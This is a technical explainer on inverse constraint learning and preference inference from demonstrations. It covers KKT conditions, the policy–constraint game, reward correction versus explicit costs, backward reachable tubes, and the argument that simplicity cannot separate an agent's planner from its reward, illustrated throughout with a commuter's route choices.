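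The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* make this precise. Under mild assumptions, any choice that is the best in its neighbourhood, given the constraints, must satisfy them. Let θ be an unknown speed limit and λ, called a multiplier, the strength of its push:

| Condition | For the cyclist | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | v ≤ θ | The rider obeys the limit |
| Non-negative multiplier | λ ≥ 0 | An upper limit can only push downwards |
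| Complementary slackness | λ(v − θ) = 0 | The limit pushes only on a rider who has reached it |
| Stationarity | −2(v − 20) − λ = 0 | The slope of the reward and the push cancel out |

When the commuter rides at 15 km/h, stationarity gives λ = 10. Since λ is not zero, complementary slackness gives θ = 15, so the observer knows the limit exactly. If the commuter rode at 20 km/h instead, λ would be zero and the limit could be 20 km/h or anything higher. An observer can locate a constraint exactly only where it is *binding*, meaning that the agent is at the limit and would go further if it could.

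*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) applies the conditions to whole robot trajectories. Its program searches for constraints and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration at once, and it can also estimate unknown parts of the demonstrator's cost function. To check whether a particular state is safe, the observer assumes that it is unsafe and runs the search again. If no solution remains, the state must be safe. Assuming that the state is safe can likewise prove that it is unsafe. If solutions remain under both assumptions, the data can't determine whether the state is safe. For the rider at 15 km/h, the test shows that 14 km/h is safe and 16 km/h is unsafe. For the rider at 20 km/h, it shows that 19 km/h is safe but can't determine whether 21 km/h is.

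Assuming only local optimality requires less of the demonstrator, who only has to choose better than the nearby alternatives, but it supports weaker conclusions. A commuter who rides the river road as well as possible satisfies this assumption even if she has never considered the park, so an observer can't infer from her river trips that the park is closed.

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) gives conditions for recovering straight-line constraints exactly. An observer who knows how many constraints there are and where each one binds can determine each constraint from enough independent binding points. In a plane, for example, two points along a straight wall fix its line. Observers rarely know this much, so the paper also gives an approximate method that adds one constraint at a time, choosing each to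 reduce the remaining violation of the KKT conditions.

Because binding points are informative, producing them on purpose helps. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, find the most uncertain part of the estimated boundary, then choose start and goal positions so that the demonstrator's best path is likely to touch it. In simulations and on a robot arm, this method located constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

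### Simulating better-paying alternatives

The KKT conditions apply only to the demonstrations, so they provide little information about places the agent never went. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, address this by simulating alternatives. They train a model on only safe demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. They then take short stretches of a demonstration, alter the actions at random and use the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned a higher reward than the original, they treat it as evidence of a constraint and train a neural network to label the states along it as forbidden.

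A short stretch of behaviour can have a higher reward simply because it leaves the agent in a worse position. For example, a shortcut may save two minutes but end on the wrong side of a river. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the estimated value of continuing from the final state to the reward for each stretch. They prove that if the demonstrator chose perfectly and the estimates are exact, any alternative with a higher total must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have followed the alternative, continued in the best permitted way and received more reward, contradicting the assumption that it chose perfectly.

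Their estimates are not exact, but the selection worked well in five simulated robot tasks, and in every task at least 92% of the alternatives they kept broke the hidden constraint. Some violations took time to appear. In a task where a two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, had to stay on one side of a fixed position, none of the alternatives broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were over it by the last.

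Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on each source of evidence separately. The table shows the share of movements in a test set that each version allowed:

| Robot and hidden limit | Truly allowed | KKT conditions only | Alternatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
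| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The conditions alone were too lax in four of the five tasks. The alternatives alone ranked states well from safe to unsafe, but without demonstrations to set the cutoff, the network rejected everything. On average, the combination was closest to the truth, about 12 percentage points away, but it was too strict in every task.

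A robot trained under the combined constraint broke the hidden limit less often than one trained with a leading earlier method, ICSDICE. The reduction ranged from 35% for the half-cheetah to 97% for the ant with a speed limit, whose violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, though it also earned about 10% less reward. ICSDICE had the advantage of learning its constraint from 200,000 additional steps of possibly unsafe behaviour, whereas Zhang and colleagues inferred theirs from safe demonstrations alone.

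The method depends on the observer knowing the reward's slope as well as its value. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned one that matched only its values, the half-cheetah broke its limit on 133.5 steps per thousand. Training the learned reward to match the slopes as well reduced this to 51.1. The predictions of movement may also be unreliable far from the demonstrations, where the observer most needs them to work out the alternatives.

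### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint inference as a game between two programs. The *policy player* looks for the policy that earns the most while respecting a proposed constraint. The *constraint player* then looks for a cost c that falls more heavily on this policy than on the demonstrator, whom they call the expert. In the notation used earlier for average total reward, they solve

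max over c and λ, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where π_E is the expert's policy and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the cost. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint player's task as training a classifier to tell the states that the policy visits from those that the expert visits.

The policy player starts by taking the park path every day. The commuter never does, so the constraint player puts a penalty on the park, and the policy player switches to the river road. If the park is the only place where the constraint player may put a penalty, the game ends there. This policy avoids the park as reliably as the commuter and averages 12 minutes, compared with the commuter's 12.6. The result fits Kim and colleagues' proof that the final policy gets at least as much reward as the expert and,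 with enough rounds, breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

The result changes if the constraint player can put a cost on any route. The policy player takes the river road on every trip and the commuter on only 80%, so a cost on that road would still distinguish them. Kim and colleagues let the policy incur as much cost as the expert, here the commuter, which would limit it to the river road on 80% of trips. The commuter's two ring trips, which are noise under the Boltzmann model, would then look like evidence of a soft constraint on using the river road.

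An advantage of the game is that standard reinforcement learning programs can play it, even in problems with far too many trajectories to sample the better-scoring ones evenly. In tests with a simulated four-legged ant, Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit and a straight boundary, but they had restricted the candidate constraints to simple functions of speed or position.

When the candidate constraints are more flexible, the game also tends to produce constraints that forbid too much. Many reinforcement learning programs keep some randomness in the policy, so the policy player visits every reachable state at least occasionally. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding every state that the expert never visited. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single path that fits three different forbidden regions equally well, although only the central region accounts for the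 agent's detour. Researchers often add a penalty that favours small constraints, but this reflects a preference for simple explanations and adds no evidence.

### Several tasks under one constraint

Kim and colleagues get new evidence by observing different tasks in the same environment. Making toast and washing up reward different actions, but a person shouldn't break plates during either. In the multi-task game, each task has its own policy player, and a single constraint must apply to all the tasks. A state that looks forbidden in one task may be an ordinary part of another.

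Suppose the commuter rides along the towpath one Saturday to visit a boathouse there. This trip shows that the towpath is open, which no number of weekday commutes had shown. On Sunday the commuter visits a friend who lives just beyond the park, 5 minutes away through it or 11 minutes around it, and goes around. Under the model with β = 0.5, the commuter would have had a 95% chance of going through the park if it were open. The Sunday trip is therefore 21 times as likely if the park is closed as if it is open, compared with a factor of only 3.2 for one commute that avoids the park.

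Kim and colleagues tested the remedy in a maze with ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. The simulated ant could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty, and the observer had to infer where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten, by taking either the average or the strictest value, also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

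The method requires the observer to know the reward for each task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by sorting trajectories into groups and inferring separate reward weights for each group but one set of constraints for all of them.

Even a well-supported constraint may cover more than the failure the agent is trying to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover all the states from which failure has become unavoidable, not just the failures. For example, a cyclist who wants to avoid hitting a barrier must also avoid approaching it too fast to stop. The inferred constraint rules out both, so it depends partly on the bicycle's brakes, and a cyclist with better brakes could safely enter some of the states it forbids.

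### How many experts exact recovery requires

More tasks help, but recovering an arbitrary constraint exactly can take a great many. Kim and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it uses each state-action pair. A limit on total cost then forms a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden policies. Because the space has one dimension for each state-action pair, determining the boundary requires as many independent points as there are pairs, just as a line in a plane requires two and a plane in ordinary space requires three.

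Each point must come from a different optimal expert, and the constraint must bind for that expert, meaning that the expert would get more reward without it. No expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. The commuter's problem would require six experts because it has six state-action pairs: three turnings, and one way of riding along each of the three roads. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves from each cell would require 648. Restricting the form of the constraint sharply reduces the number of experts needed. A speed limit, for example, has only one unknown.

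Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal, because a learner need not know the constraint in places it will never have a reason to visit. They assume that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that the true constraint is one of a finite list of candidates. The number of tasks the observer needs is then proportional to

log(number of candidates ÷ δ) × (2T)² ÷ ε²,

where T is the number of steps in a task, ε is the acceptable error per candidate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the acceptable error takes four times as many tasks, but doubling the list of candidates adds only a few. After that many tasks and enough rounds of the game, the learner will be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution, and will earn nearly as much. Both guarantees are averages over tasks, so the learner could still break the constraint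 badly in a rare one.

Lindner and colleagues are more cautious. They treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe and let the learner use only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. The observer doesn't need to know any rewards, but Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way may do very badly on a new task. Given only the weekday log, such a learner would never try the towpath, even to reach the boathouse.

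## Prohibition, dislike or inability: what an inferred constraint means

An algorithm marks the park as off limits when the commuter never rides through it, even though doing so would save time. This pattern could mean that the commuter is forbidden, unwilling or unable to use the park. The difference doesn't matter for predicting next week's commutes, but it can matter when the roads change or when someone applies the constraint to a different cyclist.

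### A penalty or a ban

Suppose nothing bars the commuter from the park, but riding there is as unpleasant as five extra minutes on the road. The park trip is then worth −15, the same as the ring road, and with β = 0.5 the choice formula gives it 15% of trips. Ten days in a row without the park would happen about 19% of the time. Stronger aversions fit the log better still:

| Aversion to the park | Predicted share of trips | Chance of ten park-free days |
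|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | under 0.001% |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 19% |
| 10 minutes | 1.5% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 0.1% | 99% |
| Park closed | 0% | 100% |

The log is only 1.16 times as likely if the park is closed as if the commuter has a 10-minute aversion to it. The observer would need about 200 park-free days to favour closure over that aversion by 20 to 1, and about 2,400, or roughly ten years of commuting, to favour it as strongly over a 15-minute aversion. However long the log, some larger aversion would fit it nearly as well as a closure does.

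The two explanations come apart when the park becomes more valuable. Suppose flooding slows both roads to 30 minutes while the park path still takes 10. A commuter with a 10-minute aversion now values the park trip at −20 and the others at −30, and takes the park on 99% of mornings. A commuter who is barred from the park rides for half an hour. (An aversion of well over 20 minutes would survive even the flood.)

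In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn against treating restrictions as large negative preferences. A finite penalty leaves an impossible action available, so if a model only penalises riding the wrong way down a one-way street, a big enough saving makes it worthwhile. They recommend removing known physical and legal exclusions from the list of available actions and using the reward only to rank what remains.

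### Folding the constraint into the reward

Many algorithms nevertheless use penalties internally. In the game between a policy and a constraint, the policy player maximises r − λc, so only the product of the weight λ and the cost c affects the policy. A cost of 1 per park trip with a weight of 10 has the same effect as a cost of 2 with a weight of 5.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore drop the weight. They search for a single cost c̃, which stands for λc, and solve

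max over c̃, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c̃) − J(π, r − c̃).

This is ordinary IRL, except that the observer already knows part of the reward. The two games are equivalent if multiplying any candidate cost by any non-negative number always gives a candidate cost. A neural network with outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, so the method uses an output with no upper limit. It also penalises the network for assigning a cost to anything the demonstrator did.

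Hugessen and colleagues compared the simplified game with an established method that keeps the weight separate, using five simulated robots that mostly had limits on their position. With a few changes to stabilise training, the simplified version earned more reward before its first violation and, by most measures, broke the limits less often. The two programs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so dropping the weight may not explain all of the gain. The researchers do not conclude that their approach is better in every case.

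*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach *inverse reward correction*. The observer looks for a correction Δr such that the expert's policy is optimal for the corrected reward r + Δr. For example, a commuter who chooses perfectly might ride by the river every day even though the park path is two minutes quicker. A correction of −2 on the park path makes the two routes equal, and anything lower makes the river better, so −3 and −300 explain the daily river trip equally well.

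### Which costs fit the behaviour

An observer who keeps the constraint explicit looks for a cost function instead. Yue and colleagues set out when a cost function is feasible, meaning that the expert's policy is the best one available under that constraint. For each action, the observer works out the expected total cost of taking it once and then behaving as the expert does. This must stand in a particular relation to the expected cost of following the expert from the start:

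| Does the expert take the action? | Would it earn more than the expert's policy? | Its cost, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | The same |
| No | Yes | Higher |
| No | No | No higher |

The middle row shows the familiar inference from an advantage the agent did not use. For the daily river rider, the park must have a higher cost than the river, and the ring road must not. Under a hard constraint the river's cost is zero, so any positive cost rules out the park completely, whether it is 0.01 or 100.

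The bottom row reflects a preference for small constraints. The daily river trip would be just as optimal if the ring road were also forbidden, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out that extra constraint. The conditions also assume a perfect expert, so they do not cover the commuter who takes the ring road on two trips in ten.

Explicit costs take more data to learn. Yue and colleagues consider an observer who queries a simulator about one state and action at a time, and receives a next state and an example of what the expert would do. They compare upper bounds on the number of queries needed to estimate each feasible set to a given accuracy. Apart from constants, the bound for costs is larger by a factor of

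1 ÷ (1 − γ)²,

which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

The extra queries are used to find which actions would have earned more than the expert's, which determines which actions need a cost. The bound also grows when the smallest such gain is tiny, because a shortcut that saves two seconds is hard to distinguish from one that saves nothing. These are only upper bounds on the number of queries needed, so the true gap could be smaller. In the experiments below, though, the corrected reward reached the expert's level sooner.

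### Taking a constraint to a new environment

Learning a correction takes less data, but the correction is only as large as it had to be in the setting where the observer learned it. Yue and colleagues show how a change of circumstances can outweigh it. In their example, an agent on a small grid heads for a goal worth 10, and a forbidden square lies on the direct path. With a discount factor of 0.7, a correction of −3 on that square is enough to make the detour better, because at the point where the paths divide, the direct path is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4.

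Then they double the value of the goal and make some moves on the grid unreliable. The correction is still −3, but the direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so an agent with the corrected reward crosses the forbidden square. The commuter likewise goes through the park after the flood, because a correction of −3 makes that trip worth −13, which is much better than half an hour on either road.

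A hard constraint can't be offset in this way. Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost function still blocks an action in the new environment if the action would beat the expert's policy in both environments. This is because the expert's old behaviour implies that the action has a positive cost, and a hard constraint permits no cost at all. The guarantee doesn't cover places that offered no advantage before. For example, a constraint learned from weekday commutes offers no protection on the towpath.

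An inferred ban can also be too broad, which makes the agent forgo reward unnecessarily. Yue and colleagues bound this loss too. The bound grows with the error in the inferred cost and with the difference between the two environments' transition probabilities. It requires that the true constraint stay the same and that every policy visit all the permitted states with at least some minimum frequency.

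They tested both approaches on four 7-by-7 grids. In the original grids, the goal was worth 1 and 5% of moves were random. In the new ones, it was worth between 2 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. The corrected rewards led agents into forbidden squares in the new grids, while agents with the inferred costs learned to avoid those squares and still earned about as much as the expert. The results were similar for a simulated half-cheetah when its rewards were raised by 10% and some noise was added to its observations. Because these tests deliberately increased the rewards, they show that corrections can fail but not how often they would in practice.

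Explicit costs have a smaller advantage for soft constraints. In one grid, the corrected reward was safe when the goal's value was 1.4 but not when it was 1.6, while the inferred cost was safe at every value tested, up to 2. But an inferred cost can also fail when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose crossing a square truly costs 1 and the limit is 0.8. An inferred cost of 0.85 is also over the limit, so it is consistent with the expert never crossing. If one attempt in ten to enter the square now slips sideways, the expected true cost of trying is 0.9, which is still over the limit. The expected inferred cost is 0.765, which is under it, so a learner that relies on the inferred cost will cross.

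Hugessen and colleagues had argued that their simplification loses nothing in transfer. The learned term matches the cost function up to a scale factor, so a learner can use it as a constraint in a new task and calculate a new weight there. This is compatible with the failures above, because Yue and colleagues kept the penalty at its original size. For the flooded commuter, a new weight would raise the 3-minute penalty until it outweighed the 20-minute saving.

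Recalculating the weight works only if the correction is confined to forbidden places. A bonus of 3 for the river would explain the daily river trips just as well as a penalty of 3 on the park would, but it wouldn't mark anything as forbidden. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by pushing the learned costs to be positive, and close to zero wherever the demonstrator went.

Using a fresh weight also assumes that there was a constraint. If the commuter only dislikes the park as much as three extra minutes of travel, then in the flood the corrected reward gives the right answer and the constraint sends the commuter on a needless half-hour ride. Neither algorithm can distinguish a constraint from a dislike here, because the original behaviour is the same in both cases. The person who chooses the algorithm decides which one to assume, perhaps without noticing.

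### Failure and inevitable failure

Even when a constraint certainly exists, the inferred version also covers the states from which breaking it has become unavoidable, as with the cyclist approaching a barrier. The difference can be large. Consider a car approaching a wall. Its stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is its speed and a is how hard it can brake:

| Speed | Brakes of 8 m/s² | Brakes of 4 m/s² |
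|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m |

A car with the stronger brakes travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres from the wall, hasn't crashed yet, but it will. Engineers call the states in which the car has already crashed the *failure set*. They call the larger set of states from which it can no longer avoid crashing the *backward reachable tube*.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that demonstrations cannot distinguish the set of failure states from the set of states that make failure inevitable. Suppose one driver's rule is never to hit the wall, and another's is never to enter a state from which a crash is inevitable. Anyone who follows the first rule also follows the second, because entering such a state would lead to a crash. The reverse is also true, because a crash is itself one of those states. The two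 rules therefore allow exactly the same driving, and drivers with the same goal will behave identically under either.

The paper then shows that the constraint game returns the larger set. In the first round, the unconstrained learner's random choices take it to every state at least occasionally, while the demonstrator never enters a doomed one. The best score that the constraint player's classifier can give a state is

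log(how often the learner visits it ÷ how often the demonstrator visits it).

The score is infinite for every doomed state and finite for all others. This result is exact only if the demonstrator eventually visits every safe state, which is more realistic when many tasks are combined.

In the paper's experiment, a simulated car drove around a circular obstacle between about 200 pairs of starts and goals. One version of the car could change speed and direction sharply, and the other was sluggish. The learned constraints resembled the doomed regions that a separate numerical method had calculated. The region was larger for the sluggish car and close to the obstacle itself for the agile one. Robots in earlier studies were often agile too, which may be why researchers assumed they were recovering the obstacles.

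### Giving the constraint to another car

If the demonstrator had the weaker brakes, the inferred constraint forbids driving at 20 m/s within 50 metres of the wall. A car with the stronger brakes could safely keep that speed until it was 25 metres away, so the constraint makes it slow down too early.

The paper also predicts excessive caution in the opposite case, when a sluggish system inherits a constraint from a moderately agile one. But this does not follow from the paper's own assumption that any state in which the agile system cannot avoid failure is also one in which the sluggish system cannot. Suppose the weaker car starts braking 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. With 25 metres left, it has slowed to 14 m/s, a speed from which the stronger car could stop in 12.5 metres. The weaker car never enters the inherited forbidden region on its way to a stop, so the constraint rules out none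 of its safe options.

The car with weaker brakes does have to plan ahead, because the inherited constraint permits 20 m/s at 30 metres, where that car is already certain to crash. A planner that simulates the whole approach with the car's actual braking ability will avoid that state, but a safety filter that checks only whether the car is in a forbidden state now will allow it.

The paper proposes recovering the wall itself by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this would return the smaller region, the one for the stronger brakes. Demonstrators with different strengths would help more, because a car that brakes well and a car that swerves well become unable to avoid the wall in different places. The overlap between their regions lies closer to the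 wall than either region alone. Another suggestion is to define constraints over features that don't depend on the vehicle, which requires the observer to know suitable features beforehand.

### Limits that belong to the demonstrator

Scobee and Sastry's model treats a legal speed limit and a weak engine in the same way, which is enough to predict how a particular car will behave on a particular road. But the speed limit applies to every car on the road, while the engine's limit applies only to cars with that engine. Which kind of limit a car has reached can't be determined from records of that car alone.

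An observer who leaves a limit out of the model will attribute its effects to the agent's preferences. Suppose a gate closes the park four days out of five, and the commuter has no aversion to the park. With β = 0.5, the commuter takes the park path on 69% of the open days, or 14% of all days. An observer who doesn't know about the gate would compare the shares of park and river trips and infer an aversion of about 5.3 minutes. A service that used this estimate to recommend flats would steer the commuter away from parks.

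Tran and colleagues give the similar example of a traveller who avoids a tolled road. The traveller may be sensitive to the price, have a deadline at a child's school, lack access to a vehicle or not know all the options. The detour may also reflect congestion caused by other drivers, or only a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the behaviour whichever of these six explanations is true. Similarly, an apparent preference for staying at home may come from childcare duties or a lack of usable transport.

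Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, study learners with abilities their demonstrators lacked. For example, a person may operate a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. The arm could move along all its axes at once, but the demonstrations are slow and broken into segments. A robot that imitates them will be slow too. A reward inferred from them can have the same flaw, because it gives high values to the actions or states the joystick imposed.

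Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward progress and ignore how the demonstrator achieved it. A neural network estimates how many steps each state is from the goal, using only the sequence of states in the demonstrations. The robot gets a reward for any move that brings it closer. An earlier version of this idea gave low values to all states outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues interpolate these values instead. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 14 steps from the goal and rejoins it five moves later, 4 steps from the goal. The four states in between count as 12, 10, 8 and 6 steps away, so every move along the shortcut earns a reward.

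In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along two edges to reach the opposite corner. The learner could also move diagonally. The new method found the diagonal, while all the others kept to the edges. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from the kind of joystick already described, the new method took 12 seconds to pick up and place an object, compared with 100 seconds for a cloned policy.

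The method suits tasks with a clear final state, and it assumes that the demonstrator's limits have nothing to do with the task. If the demonstrator went around the edges because the middle of the grid was forbidden, the same reward would encourage the robot to break that rule by cutting across. Constraint inference assumes instead that the limits are part of the task, so it would treat the middle as forbidden even if the demonstrator merely couldn't move diagonally, and the robot could end up obeying a rule that doesn't exist.

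### Evidence that would separate the explanations

One unusual day can provide much more evidence than another day of the same behaviour, which adds very little. On a morning when both roads take 30 minutes, the commuter is 75 times as likely to avoid the park if it is closed as if they have a 10-minute aversion to it. Seeing them avoid it that morning is as strong evidence of a closure as about 290 ordinary days without a park trip. A single trip through the park would rule out a permanent closure.

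High stakes can separate a price from a ban, but not one kind of ban from another. For that, the observer has to vary the person, the equipment or the activity. These are the predictions for five explanations of the empty park column in the log:

| Explanation | Roads slow to 30 minutes | Other cyclists | Commuter borrows a mountain bike | Commuter walks to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dislike of the park | Uses the park | Use the park | Avoids it | Avoids it |
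| By-law against cycling | Avoids it | Avoid it | Avoids it | Uses the park |
| Bicycle unfit for gravel | Avoids it | Use the park | Uses the park | Uses the park |
| Locked gate | Avoids it | Avoid it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| False belief in a by-law | Avoids it | Use the park | Avoids it | Uses the park |

Prohibition, dislike and inability each produce a different pattern of behaviour, but the patterns are less clear in real cases. Some cyclists ignore by-laws, and a by-law enforced only by a small fine may work more like a price than a ban. Dislike and inability can also become hard to tell apart over the years, because people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have.

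The observer can often look up the answer. Tran and colleagues list regulations, timetables, accessibility audits, vehicle specifications and people's own statements about which options they have as sources. They also suggest observing several tasks and collecting examples of behaviour known to be unacceptable. Without such information, they consider it very hard to learn a reward and a constraint together. They recommend that researchers state which constraints they knew, inferred or assumed, and test how much the estimated reward changes under other choices of constraints.

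## The assumption that the agent chooses well

To infer anything from a log, an observer needs a rule that connects what the commuter wants with what they do. So far that rule has been either perfect choice or the Boltzmann formula. People also make *choice errors* that follow neither rule, and an observer may mistake these errors for preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error has no consistent direction. An inattentive commuter might take the ring road one day and the park path the next. The Boltzmann formula describes such errors, and a longer log improves the observer's estimate of the reward if the value of β is right. A systematic error, such as believing that an open park is closed or planning only a few minutes ahead, pushes the choice the same way every time, so a longer log makes the observer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

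Some apparent random error may instead come from the effort of gathering information. Rawat and Rust describe work by Matejka and McKay on people who gather information about their options only as long as it is worth the effort. These people's choices can follow the same formula.

Short-sightedness is harder to detect than it sounds. Suppose each trip divides into the time it takes to get onto the route and the time that remains:

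| | Getting onto the route | Rest of the trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park path | 7 min | 3 min | 10 min |
| River road | 1 min | 11 min | 12 min |
| Ring road | 4 min | 11 min | 15 min |

With β = 0.5, a commuter who considers only the first column takes the river road on about 79% of trips, the ring road on 18% and the park path on 4%. This commuter would avoid the park for ten days in a row 67% of the time, which fits the log well. But an observer who assumes that the commuter compares whole trips would infer, from a long enough record, that the park is worth 6 minutes less than the river road. Since the park is 2 minutes quicker, the observer would conclude that the commuter dislikes it as much as 8 extra minutes of riding. The same observer would correctly infer a 3-minute difference between the two roads, and so would see no sign of the error.

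What the ten-day log implies therefore depends on the rule:

| How the observer thinks the commuter chooses | What the log implies |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | The two roads are worth exactly the same, and the park no more than either |
| With random error (β = 0.5) | The river road is worth 2.8 minutes more than the ring road, and the park is probably worth less than the river road |
| With random error, believing that the park is closed | The river road is worth 2.8 minutes more than the ring road, and the park could be worth anything |
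| With random error, considering only how to get onto each route | Getting onto the river road is worth 2.8 minutes more than getting onto the ring road, and the rest of each trip could be worth anything |

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Perhaps the observer could learn the rule from the behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions, even for an observer who knows the policy completely and prefers simple explanations. Their argument has five steps:

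1. Behaviour comes from a reward function and a *planner* together. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes.
2. Any reward function can produce any policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any combination that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost no complexity.
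5. The combination that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

If all five hold, a preference for simplicity will not lead the observer to the reasonable combination.

Suppose the commuter takes the river road every day. All of these combinations produce that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route, but believes that the park is closed | −1 for every minute |
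| Picks the worst route, but believes that the park is closed | +1 for every minute |
| Takes the turning with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning towards the river, 0 for everything else |
| Takes the turning with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for turning towards the river, 0 for everything else |
| Takes the river road whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The last row also proves the second step. A planner that ignores its reward would behave the same way under any reward, so the behaviour alone rules out none of them.

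This limits how well an assistant can help the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward will be at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose each of the three routes could be worth anything from −1 to 1. An assistant that recommends one route risks the maximum loss of 2, because that route may be worth −1 and another 1. Picking a route at random reduces the worst average loss to 1.33, which is still more than half of the maximum.

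When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Given any planner and reward that fit, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions also turn the policy into one of the absurd combinations, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, so these combinations are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing a combination adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is almost as simple as the original.

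The fifth step depends on how much detail a reasonable account of human error would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any particular division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes contains a lot of information that is not in the policy.

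### How well the argument holds up

The fifth step is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, partly because a precise definition of "reasonable" would solve much of the problem. But even without it, simplicity would fail to identify the agent's preferences, because of the fourth step. Describing a commuter as wanting short trips and seeking them is about as simple as describing the same commuter as wanting long trips and avoiding them.

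Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable combination. The result therefore requires a language that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" and "pick the largest" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains under definitions of complexity that count running time as well as length, or that require only the planner or only the reward to be simple.

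Watching the commuter in more cities can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but not this one, because the policy in the argument already covers every situation, including floods and diversions, and all the combinations reproduce it. They differ only in what the parts are called. The shortest program for the commuter's behaviour might well contain a table of travel times and a search for the smallest, but the program's length doesn't determine whether that table is the commuter's reward or part of a habit.

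Evidence about an agent's internal workings could help show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same decision. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Someone would still have to work out what each variable in the code represents, which is much harder for a brain.

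### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs, but people must already share some of them, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

Even the weak assumption that people usually do better, by their own standards, than they would by choosing at random excludes planners that pick the worst option. It also excludes the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than chance. It doesn't exclude the combination that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the commuter does, because under it the commuter chooses perfectly.

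Tasks with known goals can help distinguish mistakes from preferences. Suppose the commuter races to the office for a large prize and still takes the river road. The commuter presumably wants to win, so this looks like a mistake, such as a false belief that the park is closed. A commuter who races through the park but avoids it on ordinary mornings probably dislikes it. This reasoning assumes that the commuter chooses the same way both times, though people may check their route more carefully when there is a prize.

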